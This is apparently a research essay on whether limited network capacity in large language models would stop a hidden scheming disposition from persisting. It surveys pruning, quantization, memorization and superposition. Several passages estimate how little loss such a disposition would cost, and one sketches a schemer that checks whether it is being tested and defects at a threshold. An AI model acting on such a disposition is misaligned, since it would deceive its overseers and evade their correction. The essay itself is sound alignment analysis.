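Frontier models train on tens of trillions of tokens. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 1.88 nats, or 2.7 bits, per token. Encoding the training text using the model's own predictions would therefore take about 54 trillion bits, which is 15 to 27 times what the weights can hold. Spread over the whole corpus, the weights' capacity is 0.1 to 0.18 bits per token, so the model cannot store its training text word for word.

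This comparison gives much the same answer for a model of any size trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The text comes to at least 54 bits per parameter, and somewhat more for a small model, which predicts it less well. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore looks about as overloaded as one with 1 trillion, and training on more tokens per parameter makes both look more overloaded. So the comparison doesn't establish that the weights are full, and it can't show whether larger models are shorter of capacity than small ones.

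Whether a model runs short of capacity also depends on what it is expected to store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, 20.5 billion words in total, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A network with 7 billion parameters could hold that, and one with 1 trillion could hold over 140 times as much. Other collections are much larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters with 100 passes over the data. Basareh and colleagues object that the experiments behind this estimate used only 50 to 200 passes, although recall kept improving up to about 1,000. With enough repetition, the database should fit into a smaller model.

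### Facts that appear too seldom

A network's weights can remain partly empty even when the training corpus far exceeds their capacity, because the network stores little of what appears only once or twice. In ordinary pretraining, memorizing a string that never recurs does not lower the loss on later batches, and later updates for other material can overwrite what was stored.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) shows how slowly storage builds up. It describes a system that trains language models to produce web addresses in answer to search queries. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 32 million addresses, had stored 0.19 bits per parameter after two exposures to each pair of query and address, and 0.69 after sixteen. Each doubling of exposures multiplied the amount stored by about 1.5, with no sign of levelling off. After two exposures, the model therefore still had much left to learn and ample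 capacity to store it.

Individual facts behave the same way. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) inserted invented biographies into natural text and varied how often each fact appeared. Networks rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models that continue pretraining on new documents make small, short-lived gains on rarely mentioned entities, some of which no model ever learned. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the extreme case, a mixed dataset in which most of the text described people who appeared 0.05 to 0.2 times each on average. The networks learned practically nothing about these people.

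Filling a network also gets harder as it goes on. Song and Ye measured how many passes over a set of random labels a network needs before it gets 99% of them right. If f is the information in the labels as a fraction of the network's capacity, the number of passes is roughly

12 × e^(11.1f)

This formula implies that a network needs about 37 passes to use a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 to use half. The formula comes from very small networks trained under unusual conditions, and the numbers would surely differ for a language model. But if the number of passes needed also rises steeply for language models, a large model that sees most facts only a few times will stop well short of the ceilings measured in the laboratory tests.

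A defender of the capacity argument could reply that a network can be full, in practice, for facts that appear at a given frequency, even if its weights could hold more. With 100 exposures per fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored no more than 1 bit per parameter however many people the dataset contained, although the same weights could hold twice as much. A new item that appeared equally often would have to compete with the old ones for capacity.

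But the competition would then be partly for training exposure rather than for capacity. More repetition would have let the network keep both the old facts and the new one, but it would not help a network already at its ceiling of 2 bits per parameter. If a scheming disposition influenced the model's behaviour throughout training, it would also get far more exposures than a rare fact, such as a birth date on an obscure web page, and it could be stored in capacity that such facts had left unused.

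## What pruning and quantization show about unused capacity

If rare facts leave part of a network's weights unused, developers should be able to remove something from a trained network without making it worse. They often try this because smaller models are cheaper to run, and people usually cite their successes as evidence that large language models have unused capacity.

### Ways to shrink a trained network

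Pruning deletes parts of a network after training. The finest kind sets individual weights to zero, usually those that contribute least to a layer's output on some sample text. Coarser kinds delete whole layers or, in a mixture of experts, whole experts. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A weight is normally stored in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values, while 4 bits allow only 16.

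If a network works just as well after pruning removes half its parameters, that half seems to have contributed nothing, and something new could take its place. Whether quantization reveals unused capacity depends on the precision. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, so even a full network should work just as well afterward. Rounding to 4 bits removed most of their capacity, so a model that works just as well at 4 bits was probably not full, unless its developers used a much better rounding method.

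### Layer removal in 2024

Each layer adds something to the list of numbers it receives and passes on the sum. For a network with L layers, the final list is

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

where x_0 is the list for the input token and f_i(x_i) is what layer i adds. If a layer adds little, the next layer would receive almost the same input without it.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted the block of consecutive layers whose output pointed most nearly in the same direction as its input. They then trained adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to compensate for the missing layers. They tested seven open models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, the Llama-2 models stayed close to their full score (about 69% for the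 largest) until 45% to 55% of their layers were removed. The threshold was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Beyond these points, scores dropped abruptly to the level of guessing.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed about a quarter of the parameters in the same way, with no repair training at all.

| Model | Parameters removed | Average of 13 tests, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
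|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 27.1% | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 24.6% | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 |

The MMLU scores of the two Llama models hardly changed after pruning, although the paper's introduction gives a lower score for the pruned 13B model, 52.2. But the averages don't show some complete failures, such as Llama-2 7B's drop from 19.4 to 0.7 on a summarisation test.

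The capacity argument is about loss, and loss did not hold up nearly as well. When Men and colleagues removed five of the 32 layers from a quantized Llama-2 7B, its MMLU score stayed at 43.17, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.35 nats. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a model trained from the start without those five layers' worth of parameters would have a loss only about 0.01 nats higher. Even deleting the single layer that changed its input least added 0.04 nats, about 20 times the increase the law gives for a model one layer smaller. The removed layers were therefore helping to predict text, even though removing them did not lower the MMLU score.

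Repair training reverses most of the increase in loss from pruning. In experiments by Gromov and colleagues, the loss after repair rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Any amount of pruning hurt performance on grade-school maths problems and on a test of common-sense reasoning.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* that even more retraining does not fully restore a pruned model's ability to write out solutions. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1 8B and retrained it on answers that the intact model had written. It kept nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but 63% on tests where it had to write out a solution. In a more favourable test, they retrained all the weights of pruned models on maths problems of the same kind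 as the test. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Removing one layer near the middle could make a model fail at sums like (7 + 5) − 6, even when it had to produce only the first token of the answer.

### Which models can spare the most

The models in the 2024 studies are old, and newer small ones seem to tolerate less. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, removing from 10% to 90% in steps. They fitted the results with

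S = S₀ × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

where S₀ is the intact model's score, r is the fraction removed, and P₀ and α are constants that differ between models and tasks. Large models such as LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B stayed competitive up to 30% or 40% pruning. Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini, small recent models with high scores for their size, dropped sharply before 20%. (A sentence in the paper's conclusion has sensitivity increasing with size, contrary to this comparison.)

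Size alone cannot explain how well a model tolerates pruning. OPT-2.7B is slightly smaller than Llama-3.2 3B and comes from an older family. Based on the fitted constants, it keeps about 78% of its average score after 20% of the model is pruned, while the Llama model keeps about 46%. The fit for the Llama model is loose, and a model that starts with a higher score has more to lose, but the gap is wide. Gromov and colleagues suggested that overtraining might make parameters less redundant. If so, the newer model is harder to prune because it uses more of its weights.

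Most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted the lowest-scoring half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which has about 1 trillion parameters. They scored each expert by the size of its output, weighted by how strongly the network relied on it. They reported that coding performance fell by at most 2%.

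In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half the experts from a smaller, newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, choosing them with a sample of text that was 70% coding. The pruned model solved 89.6% of the problems in one programming test, up from 89.0% before pruning, but fell from 77.2% to 72.8% on a second test. Its loss on code rose by only 0.02 nats. On general conversation, loss rose by 0.84 nats, a very large increase, which suggests that the deleted experts held abilities that the coding tests didn't require. Removing only a quarter of the experts still raised loss on conversation by 0.11 nats.

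Some models come closer than others to having spare experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) measures loss on Wikipedia text after replacing some of a model's experts with constant outputs. With a quarter of the experts replaced, loss rose by 0.02 nats per word for Moonlight, 0.15 for a DeepSeek model, and 0.57 for OLMoE. With half replaced, even Moonlight's loss rose by 0.47 nats per word.

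These results are easily confused with savings in computation. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that twelve recent mixture-of-experts models can often skip some of the experts selected for a given token, and that larger models and those that reason at length tolerate this best. The skipped experts remain in the network, available for other tokens, so the finding concerns spare computation and doesn't show whether the models have spare storage.

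Jha also compared pruning with quantization at equal memory. When memory allowed at least 3 bits per weight, quantizing the whole model, which stores every weight less precisely, was never worse than deleting experts from it. This suggests that the useful information is spread over most of the weights, with little in their finer digits.

### Quantization damage and training text

The damage done by quantization depends on how much text the model has seen. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small models on up to 26 billion tokens, rounded the finished weights, and fitted the resulting increase in loss with

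δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where P is the number of bits per weight after rounding and C is a constant. Ten times as much text multiplies the damage by 3.2, ten times as many parameters divides it by 2.2, and each extra bit of precision divides it by 5.4. Past a certain amount of text, further training makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text compresses more information into its weights, so that the same disturbance destroys more. If this is right, overtrained models are more densely packed, and quantization damage is a rough gauge of how full a network is.

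*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) arrives at a similar law from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters:

δ = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

The paper proposes using the damage from quantization to judge how completely a model has been trained. The table gives the paper's predictions of how much text a model must be trained on before 4-bit rounding adds 0.2 nats to its loss.

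| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,440 |
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 640 |
| 70 billion | 17 trillion | 250 |
| 405 billion | 48 trillion | 120 |

For a given amount of training text, larger models show less damage, which fits the idea that they have more room. But developers train larger models on more text. Because the exponent on D is larger than the one on N in both laws, damage grows with model size when the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. A model 1,000 times larger would show about three times as much damage under the first law and eight times as much under the second. By this measure, frontier models trained at the usual ratio would be more densely packed than small ones, which favours the capacity argument. However, this extrapolates very far, since none of the models used to fit either law were trained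 on more than about 200 billion tokens.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) raises a more basic objection to using quantization damage as a gauge of unused capacity. It argues that earlier studies mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the amount of training text. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers normally lower it towards the end of training. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, trained at a constant rate for about 10 trillion tokens before the rate was lowered. Quantization damage rose early, stayed nearly flat while the rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate fell. In controlled runs with 160 million parameters, models trained on anywhere from 10 to 100 billion tokens suffered comparable damage once the rate had fallen.

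The amount of training text probably still matters somewhat. Kumar and colleagues repeated their test on their smallest model with a different schedule for lowering the learning rate and still found that damage grew with more text. Damage grew slowly even in the 70-million-parameter runs by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues. But they also found that, of two models with the same size and similar loss, the one trained at a higher learning rate was damaged less by rounding. Quantization damage measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change, which need not track how much the weights store.

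### From removable to free

A multiple-choice test is a poor way to check whether removing weights harmed a model. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero and compared its answers on questions that the intact model could answer both in its own words and from a list of options. After pruning, the model could still pick the right option but no longer produce the answer itself for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian and 39% in Swahili. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically fallen from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking. A token ranked third cannot have a probability above one third, so the loss on it is at least 1.1 nats.

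These results also offer some evidence of spare capacity. When Wen and colleagues drew ten answers to each question instead of one, the right answer was among them 56.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Much of the knowledge had survived the loss of half the weights, but the right answer was no longer more likely than wrong ones. We would expect this if the network stored the knowledge with considerable redundancy.

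Redundant weights may still be useful to a network, so they aren't necessarily free capacity. Suppose two groups of weights compute the same thing and the network averages their outputs. Deleting one group and doubling the other's output would lose nothing, but while both are present, an error in one does only half the damage. Training produces such errors because every batch of text pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates lead to regions where the loss rises more gently around the final weights, so training with more noise may well make networks more tolerant of these errors. They did not look for duplicate circuits, and nobody has shown that duplicates explain the results of pruning. If they do, a scheming disposition could occupy one copy's weights, leaving the network with less protection against errors. That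 would probably raise the loss by much less than displacing a unique piece of knowledge.

Some weights may also be removable at the end of training but useful earlier, because extra weights give gradient descent more ways to reach a good solution. A disposition that formed early would have competed for those weights, while one that formed late, for instance in reinforcement learning, might use them without displacing anything useful. Gromov and colleagues ask whether longer training would lead networks to make better use of their prunable layers. If it would, a disposition stored in those layers could still raise the eventual loss by taking up capacity that later learning would have used.

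Damage from pruning doesn't show that a network is full, either. If every layer were half empty, deleting any one of them would destroy the half in use, and the loss would rise sharply even though every layer had room. This may partly explain why removing five layers from Llama-2 7B added over 30 times as much loss as the scaling law predicts for a model trained at the smaller size from the start. Pruning tests whether unused capacity lies in pieces that an experimenter can cut out, but a disposition could occupy small amounts of unused capacity in many places.

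### Adding content at a fixed size

A more direct test is to train the network on new content while also training it to keep its old predictions. If it learns the new content without any rise in its loss on the old, it must have had spare capacity. If its loss on the old content rises whenever it improves on the new, however long it is trained and however the two objectives are weighted, limited capacity is the likely cause.

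In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained two networks with 6 million parameters each, mainly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for any change in their predictions on text like that of the original training. The first network improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages. Among networks of different sizes trained to the same English loss, the larger ones lost less English.

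This is much better evidence than pruning that a network's weights can fill up, and that overtraining fills them. It also shows that the compute-optimal network, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, clearly has spare room. The heavily trained network is an extreme case. Kumar and colleagues count Llama-3 8B as overtrained at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, which is still far fewer than that network had. A network of 6 million parameters is also more than 100,000 times smaller than one with 1 trillion, and a second language is a lot to add.

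Even the first network's unused capacity could have served another purpose. If the extra training had been on English instead, the network's English would have improved, partly by using that same capacity.

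## How features share the same dimensions

A scheming disposition would have to share the residual stream as well as the weights. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. A model with a trillion weights may have only about 10,000 numbers in this list, and all the information the model carries at a given token has to fit into them.

Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, use "feature" to mean a property that a network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. They usually assume that the network marks a feature as present by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, the feature's direction, to its list of activations. In superposition, the network represents more features than the list has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The standard account is *Toy Models of Superposition*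 (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research.

### Two features in one dimension

The toy network receives a long list x of feature values, most of them zero, compresses it into a short list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between y and x.

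The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network gives the first feature the direction +1 and the second −1, so a value of +1 means the first is present and −1 means the second is. ReLU keeps the two apart by setting the absent feature's negative value to zero. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero and the network treats both as absent.

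The expected squared error of this scheme is 2p². If the network gave the dimension to one feature and ignored the other, the error would be p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. For features that are each present 1% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because without it, no readout can explain more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

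Three features can share a plane in the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, it pushes the other two readings below zero, where ReLU removes the error. Larger networks also have small positive errors. A negative offset can remove these, but it also weakens real signals. Elhage and colleagues found pairs, triangles and pentagons of this kind in trained toy networks. Depending on how rare and important the features were, training gave some their own dimension, made others share, and dropped the rest.

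### The least possible overlap

The overlap of two directions is their dot product. For vectors of length 1, it is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. When ν such vectors share m dimensions, and ν is larger than m, at least one pair must have an overlap (ignoring its sign) of

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. To see why, write all the overlaps in a ν by ν table, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. The table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to ν. The squares of its entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that total is smallest, at ν²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the ν self-overlaps leaves ν(ν − m)/m to divide among ν(ν − 1) entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)), and the largest cannot be below the average.

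As ν grows, this minimum rises toward a limit of 1/m. With 10,000 dimensions, it is 0.00005 for 20,000 directions and 0.000099 for a million, and the limit is 0.0001, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.01. Most of the increase therefore happens early. Adding one direction to a million raises the minimum average by about one part in 100 million.

The bound describes the best arrangement, and a network may not find it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) also points out that at most m(m + 1)/2 directions can be equally spaced in this way, which is about 50 million for 10,000 dimensions. Beyond that number, some pairs have to be closer together.

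### Dropping rare features or keeping them all

Liu and colleagues used a version of the toy model to study how the loss depends on m. They gave the features unequal frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights. Strong decay made the network represent only the most frequent features, while negative decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, made it represent nearly all the features.

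In the first case, weak superposition, the common features hardly interfere with one another and the network doesn't represent the rest. The loss is 4/3 times the sum of the unrepresented features' frequencies, where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. The loss falls more slowly with m when there are more rare features. If the frequency of the feature at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1).

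In strong superposition, the network keeps every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. Squared overlaps are about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. When frequencies are very unequal (α above 1.5), the loss falls faster, as 1/m^(2(α−1)). At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss.

Liu and colleagues examined four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which turns the model's final vector of m numbers into next-token probabilities. The mean squared overlap of these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. For the Chinchilla models, whose parameter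 counts grew as m^2.52, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. They conclude that language models are in the strong regime.

This is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues note that the overlap measurements cover only the final matrix and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the loss from processing in the layers, which they expect to be about as large as the loss from overlap. They also expect processing to matter more above 70 billion parameters, the range of frontier models, where developers have mostly added depth.

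### Dormant and constantly active dispositions

Under weak superposition, a second policy can get a dimension only by taking one from another feature. Suppose a network has 10,000 dimensions and a million possible features, with frequencies proportional to 1/i and one feature active per token on average. The 10,000th feature is then active on about one token in 144,000, and rarer features get no dimension. A policy active on one token in a million would rank about 70,000th, too low to get a dimension based on its frequency. If it had one anyway, it would displace the 10,000th feature and raise the loss by about one part in 46,000, regardless of how often the policy was active.

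The capacity argument assumes something close to this. Giving the dimension back to the displaced feature would lower the training loss, but only by a tiny amount.

Under strong superposition, a model can represent a scheming disposition without dropping any other feature. The disposition gets a direction that overlaps slightly with all the others, and it adds noise to them only while it is active. With 10,000 dimensions, a feature of strength 1 typically changes the reading of another feature by 0.01, a squared error of 0.0001. The average squared error is 0.0001 if the feature is active on every token, but only 10^−10 if it is active on one token in a million.

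These errors add to the noise that ordinary features already cause. If 100 features of similar strength are active on each token, they give every reading a squared error of about 0.01. A disposition active at every step would increase this by 1%, and the dormant one by one part in 100 million. The toy experiments by Liu and colleagues support this way of counting, since loss in them was roughly proportional to the average number of features active at once.

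Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 1 trillion parameters has about 0.032 nats of loss due to its limited size. The table shows what each case would add if all of that loss came from dropped or overlapping features.

| Case | Rise in size-related loss | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Weak superposition, one dimension taken | 1 part in 46,000 | 7 × 10^−7 |
| Strong superposition, active on one token in a million | 1 part in 100 million | 3 × 10^−10 |
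| Strong superposition, active on every token | 1% | 3 × 10^−4 |

The entries are order-of-magnitude estimates. The figure of 100 active features is an assumption, and with 10 the last two rows would be ten times larger. The comparison between those two rows is more reliable because it depends only on how often the disposition is active.

A feature that is active on every token causes interference only if its strength varies, because each readout could subtract a constant. A disposition would therefore raise the loss in this way if it kept working something out, with intermediate results that changed from token to token. Ten such results would add about 0.003 nats, more than the scaling law gives for losing a tenth of the parameters. But a schemer that checks at every step whether it is being tested could read features that a capable model has anyway, without adding any of its own until the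 answer mattered.

Rare features also have fewer chances to do harm, because interference matters only if something reads the affected direction. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that exist only because two features' directions overlap, and that are useless or harmful to the model. It cites earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in which many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

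Rarity also has a drawback for the schemer, because other features interfere with its signal. In the example with 100 active features, the noise in any reading has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose the model defects whenever the reading for "the moment has come" exceeds 0.5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it will cross that threshold about once in 3.5 million tokens, giving roughly two false alarms for every seven real ones. Some false alarms would occur in training and could expose the disposition. A higher threshold or a stronger signal would help. Requiring several readings to agree would also help, but it takes more weights.

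Features that share dimensions interfere less in larger models because those models are wider. If parameter count grows as m^2.52, where m is the width, a model with 1 trillion parameters is about 15 times as wide as one with 1 billion, and the squared overlap between two of its features is about 15 times smaller.

### Storing a feature and computing it

The discussion so far covers only how the disposition's conclusion is stored in the list. The model also has to compute that conclusion, and the known bounds on computation are much tighter than those on storage.

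The simplest computation to study is an AND, a new feature that is active exactly when two given features are. Shi and colleagues compare the main results. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store d′ of them in a number of dimensions proportional to log d′, so the number it can store grows exponentially with its width. Computing them takes more width. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks that can compute any list of d′ ANDs, given the right parameters. The parameters need on the order of d′ log d′ bits to specify the list. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, the width must then be at least proportional to √(d′ log d′). Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to this limit, with a width proportional to √d′ × log d′ when no more than two inputs are active.

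The lower bound implies that a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features of this kind. For a width of 10,000, that is around ten million, ignoring constant factors. The number of weights in a layer also grows as m², so the limit on computation is in effect a limit on parameters.

Some families of computation need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that one layer can make every pairwise AND of d features readable at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active, and the readout for a given pair averages the neurons connected to both. If the inputs are in superposition, the width needed grows only slightly faster than √d, although there are about d²/2 pairs. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit because the list of outputs is fixed, so the weights don't have to specify it. The result also concerns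 only very large d. When each input has its own neuron, the bound contains the eighth power of log d, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

Training does not necessarily find such constructions. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. It spread its neurons over all 100 only when the experimenters penalised large errors more heavily, for instance by using the fourth power of the error. Squared error is enough to produce sharing when the network only has to store features, so computation may be in the weak regime even where storage is in the strong regime.

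Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, draws a similar distinction from scaling laws. Two models can have the same number of parameters when one has twice the width and a quarter of the layers of the other. They reach nearly the same loss, so they have presumably learned the same features, but the wider one has half as many neurons and must fit twice as many features into each. By a standard bound, features packed more tightly have to be rarer, yet a feature's rarity depends on the text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that superposition cannot fully explain how models represent features if equally good models trained on the same text learn the same features. Katta attributes the conflict to computing capacity depending on the number of parameters while representational capacity depends on the number of neurons. But the two assumptions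 conflict only if the models are packed up to the bound, and either model could have room left.

The same bound gives another estimate of how many dimensions a dormant feature takes up. The number needed per feature is proportional to p ln(1/p), where p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active. Up to a constant factor, a feature active on one token in a million needs about 0.000014 of a dimension, compared with 0.046 for a feature active on one token in a hundred.

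Representing a disposition's conclusion can therefore take almost no capacity, but the circuit that computes it still requires weights. Picking out one pair among a million features takes about 39 bits, or 11 to 20 parameters at the measured storage rates, so a single AND of existing features also takes little capacity. The total capacity required depends on how many such steps the disposition adds.

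### The dispute over neurons

Neurons are the units in the layers that process each position separately. Each neuron computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Many neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs. Superposition had been the leading explanation, but in late 2026 several researchers questioned whether networks pack unrelated features together at all.

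In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Its evidence on crowding comes from versions of an image model, InceptionV1, retrained with an improved design, the largest 300 times the size of the smallest. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

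*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. In the cases it sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in an open Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two unrelated facts that call for the same output. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those researchers extract by training a second network.

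Other results are harder to reconcile with largely idle neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts of a Qwen model raised loss by 2.9%. That is a large rise for the capacity argument, though the paper calls it modest. On a loss of 2 nats it comes to about 0.06 nats, nearly twice the whole size-related loss of a model with 1 trillion parameters. Weak activations evidently carry a good deal of information.

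*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed per token. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts cover all layers together, and neurons are not the same as features. But if activity in the residual stream grows in a similar way, 100 active features is probably too low for a large model, and one more would add less than 1% to the noise.

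Superposition would remain even if every neuron responded to only one feature. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, from polysemanticity, which concerns what individual neurons respond to. A layer commonly has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The neurons' output vectors must therefore overlap, with an average squared overlap of at least 3/(4m), where m is the number of residual stream dimensions, and dozens of layers write to the same stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that a network with spare room does not need it.

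Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. In another experiment, the sum of two vectors produced a behaviour unrelated to either. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how models normally represent things. They do show that one direction need not correspond to one feature, so a disposition might not need a direction of its own.

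The dissent affects how a disposition would displace other content more than it affects the size of the loss. If Cammarata is right about crowding, a disposition that takes over a neuron in a full layer would force related concepts to merge, and the model would lose a fine distinction instead of picking up noise everywhere. A typical modern neuron has three weights for each dimension of the residual stream, or 30,000 weights at a width of 10,000. At the scaling law's value per parameter in a 1-trillion-parameter model, those weights reduce loss by about 3 × 10^−10 nats, the same as the figure for the dormant feature in the table. A hundred neurons would reduce it by 3 × 10^−8, still far below the loss from a single new feature that varied at every token.

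## Rare facts and where the remaining loss lies

If a scheming disposition pushes something out of a network, training should drop whatever helps prediction least. In a large model, this is likely to come from the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in training text. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that most knowledge in web text appears infrequently, and that models still fail on these rare facts although scaling has raised their average performance.

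### The frequency cut-off

Suppose that facts come up in text with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so that the fact at rank i appears in proportion to 1/i. Suppose also that every fact takes the same number of bits, and that a network stores facts in order of frequency until it runs out of room. A network with room for K facts then knows everything down to rank K and nothing beyond it. If there are M facts altogether, the share of all mentions that it can predict is

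(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ ln K / ln M

K is proportional to the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, 2.3/ln M. If M is a trillion facts, that is about 8 percentage points.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a similar argument, but with the number of facts above the cut-off growing logarithmically. That number grows in proportion to the network's size, and only those facts' share of mentions grows logarithmically. A test will therefore show the logarithmic trend if it asks about facts roughly as often as they appear in text, or if its questions are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of frequency, but not if they are a random sample of all facts.

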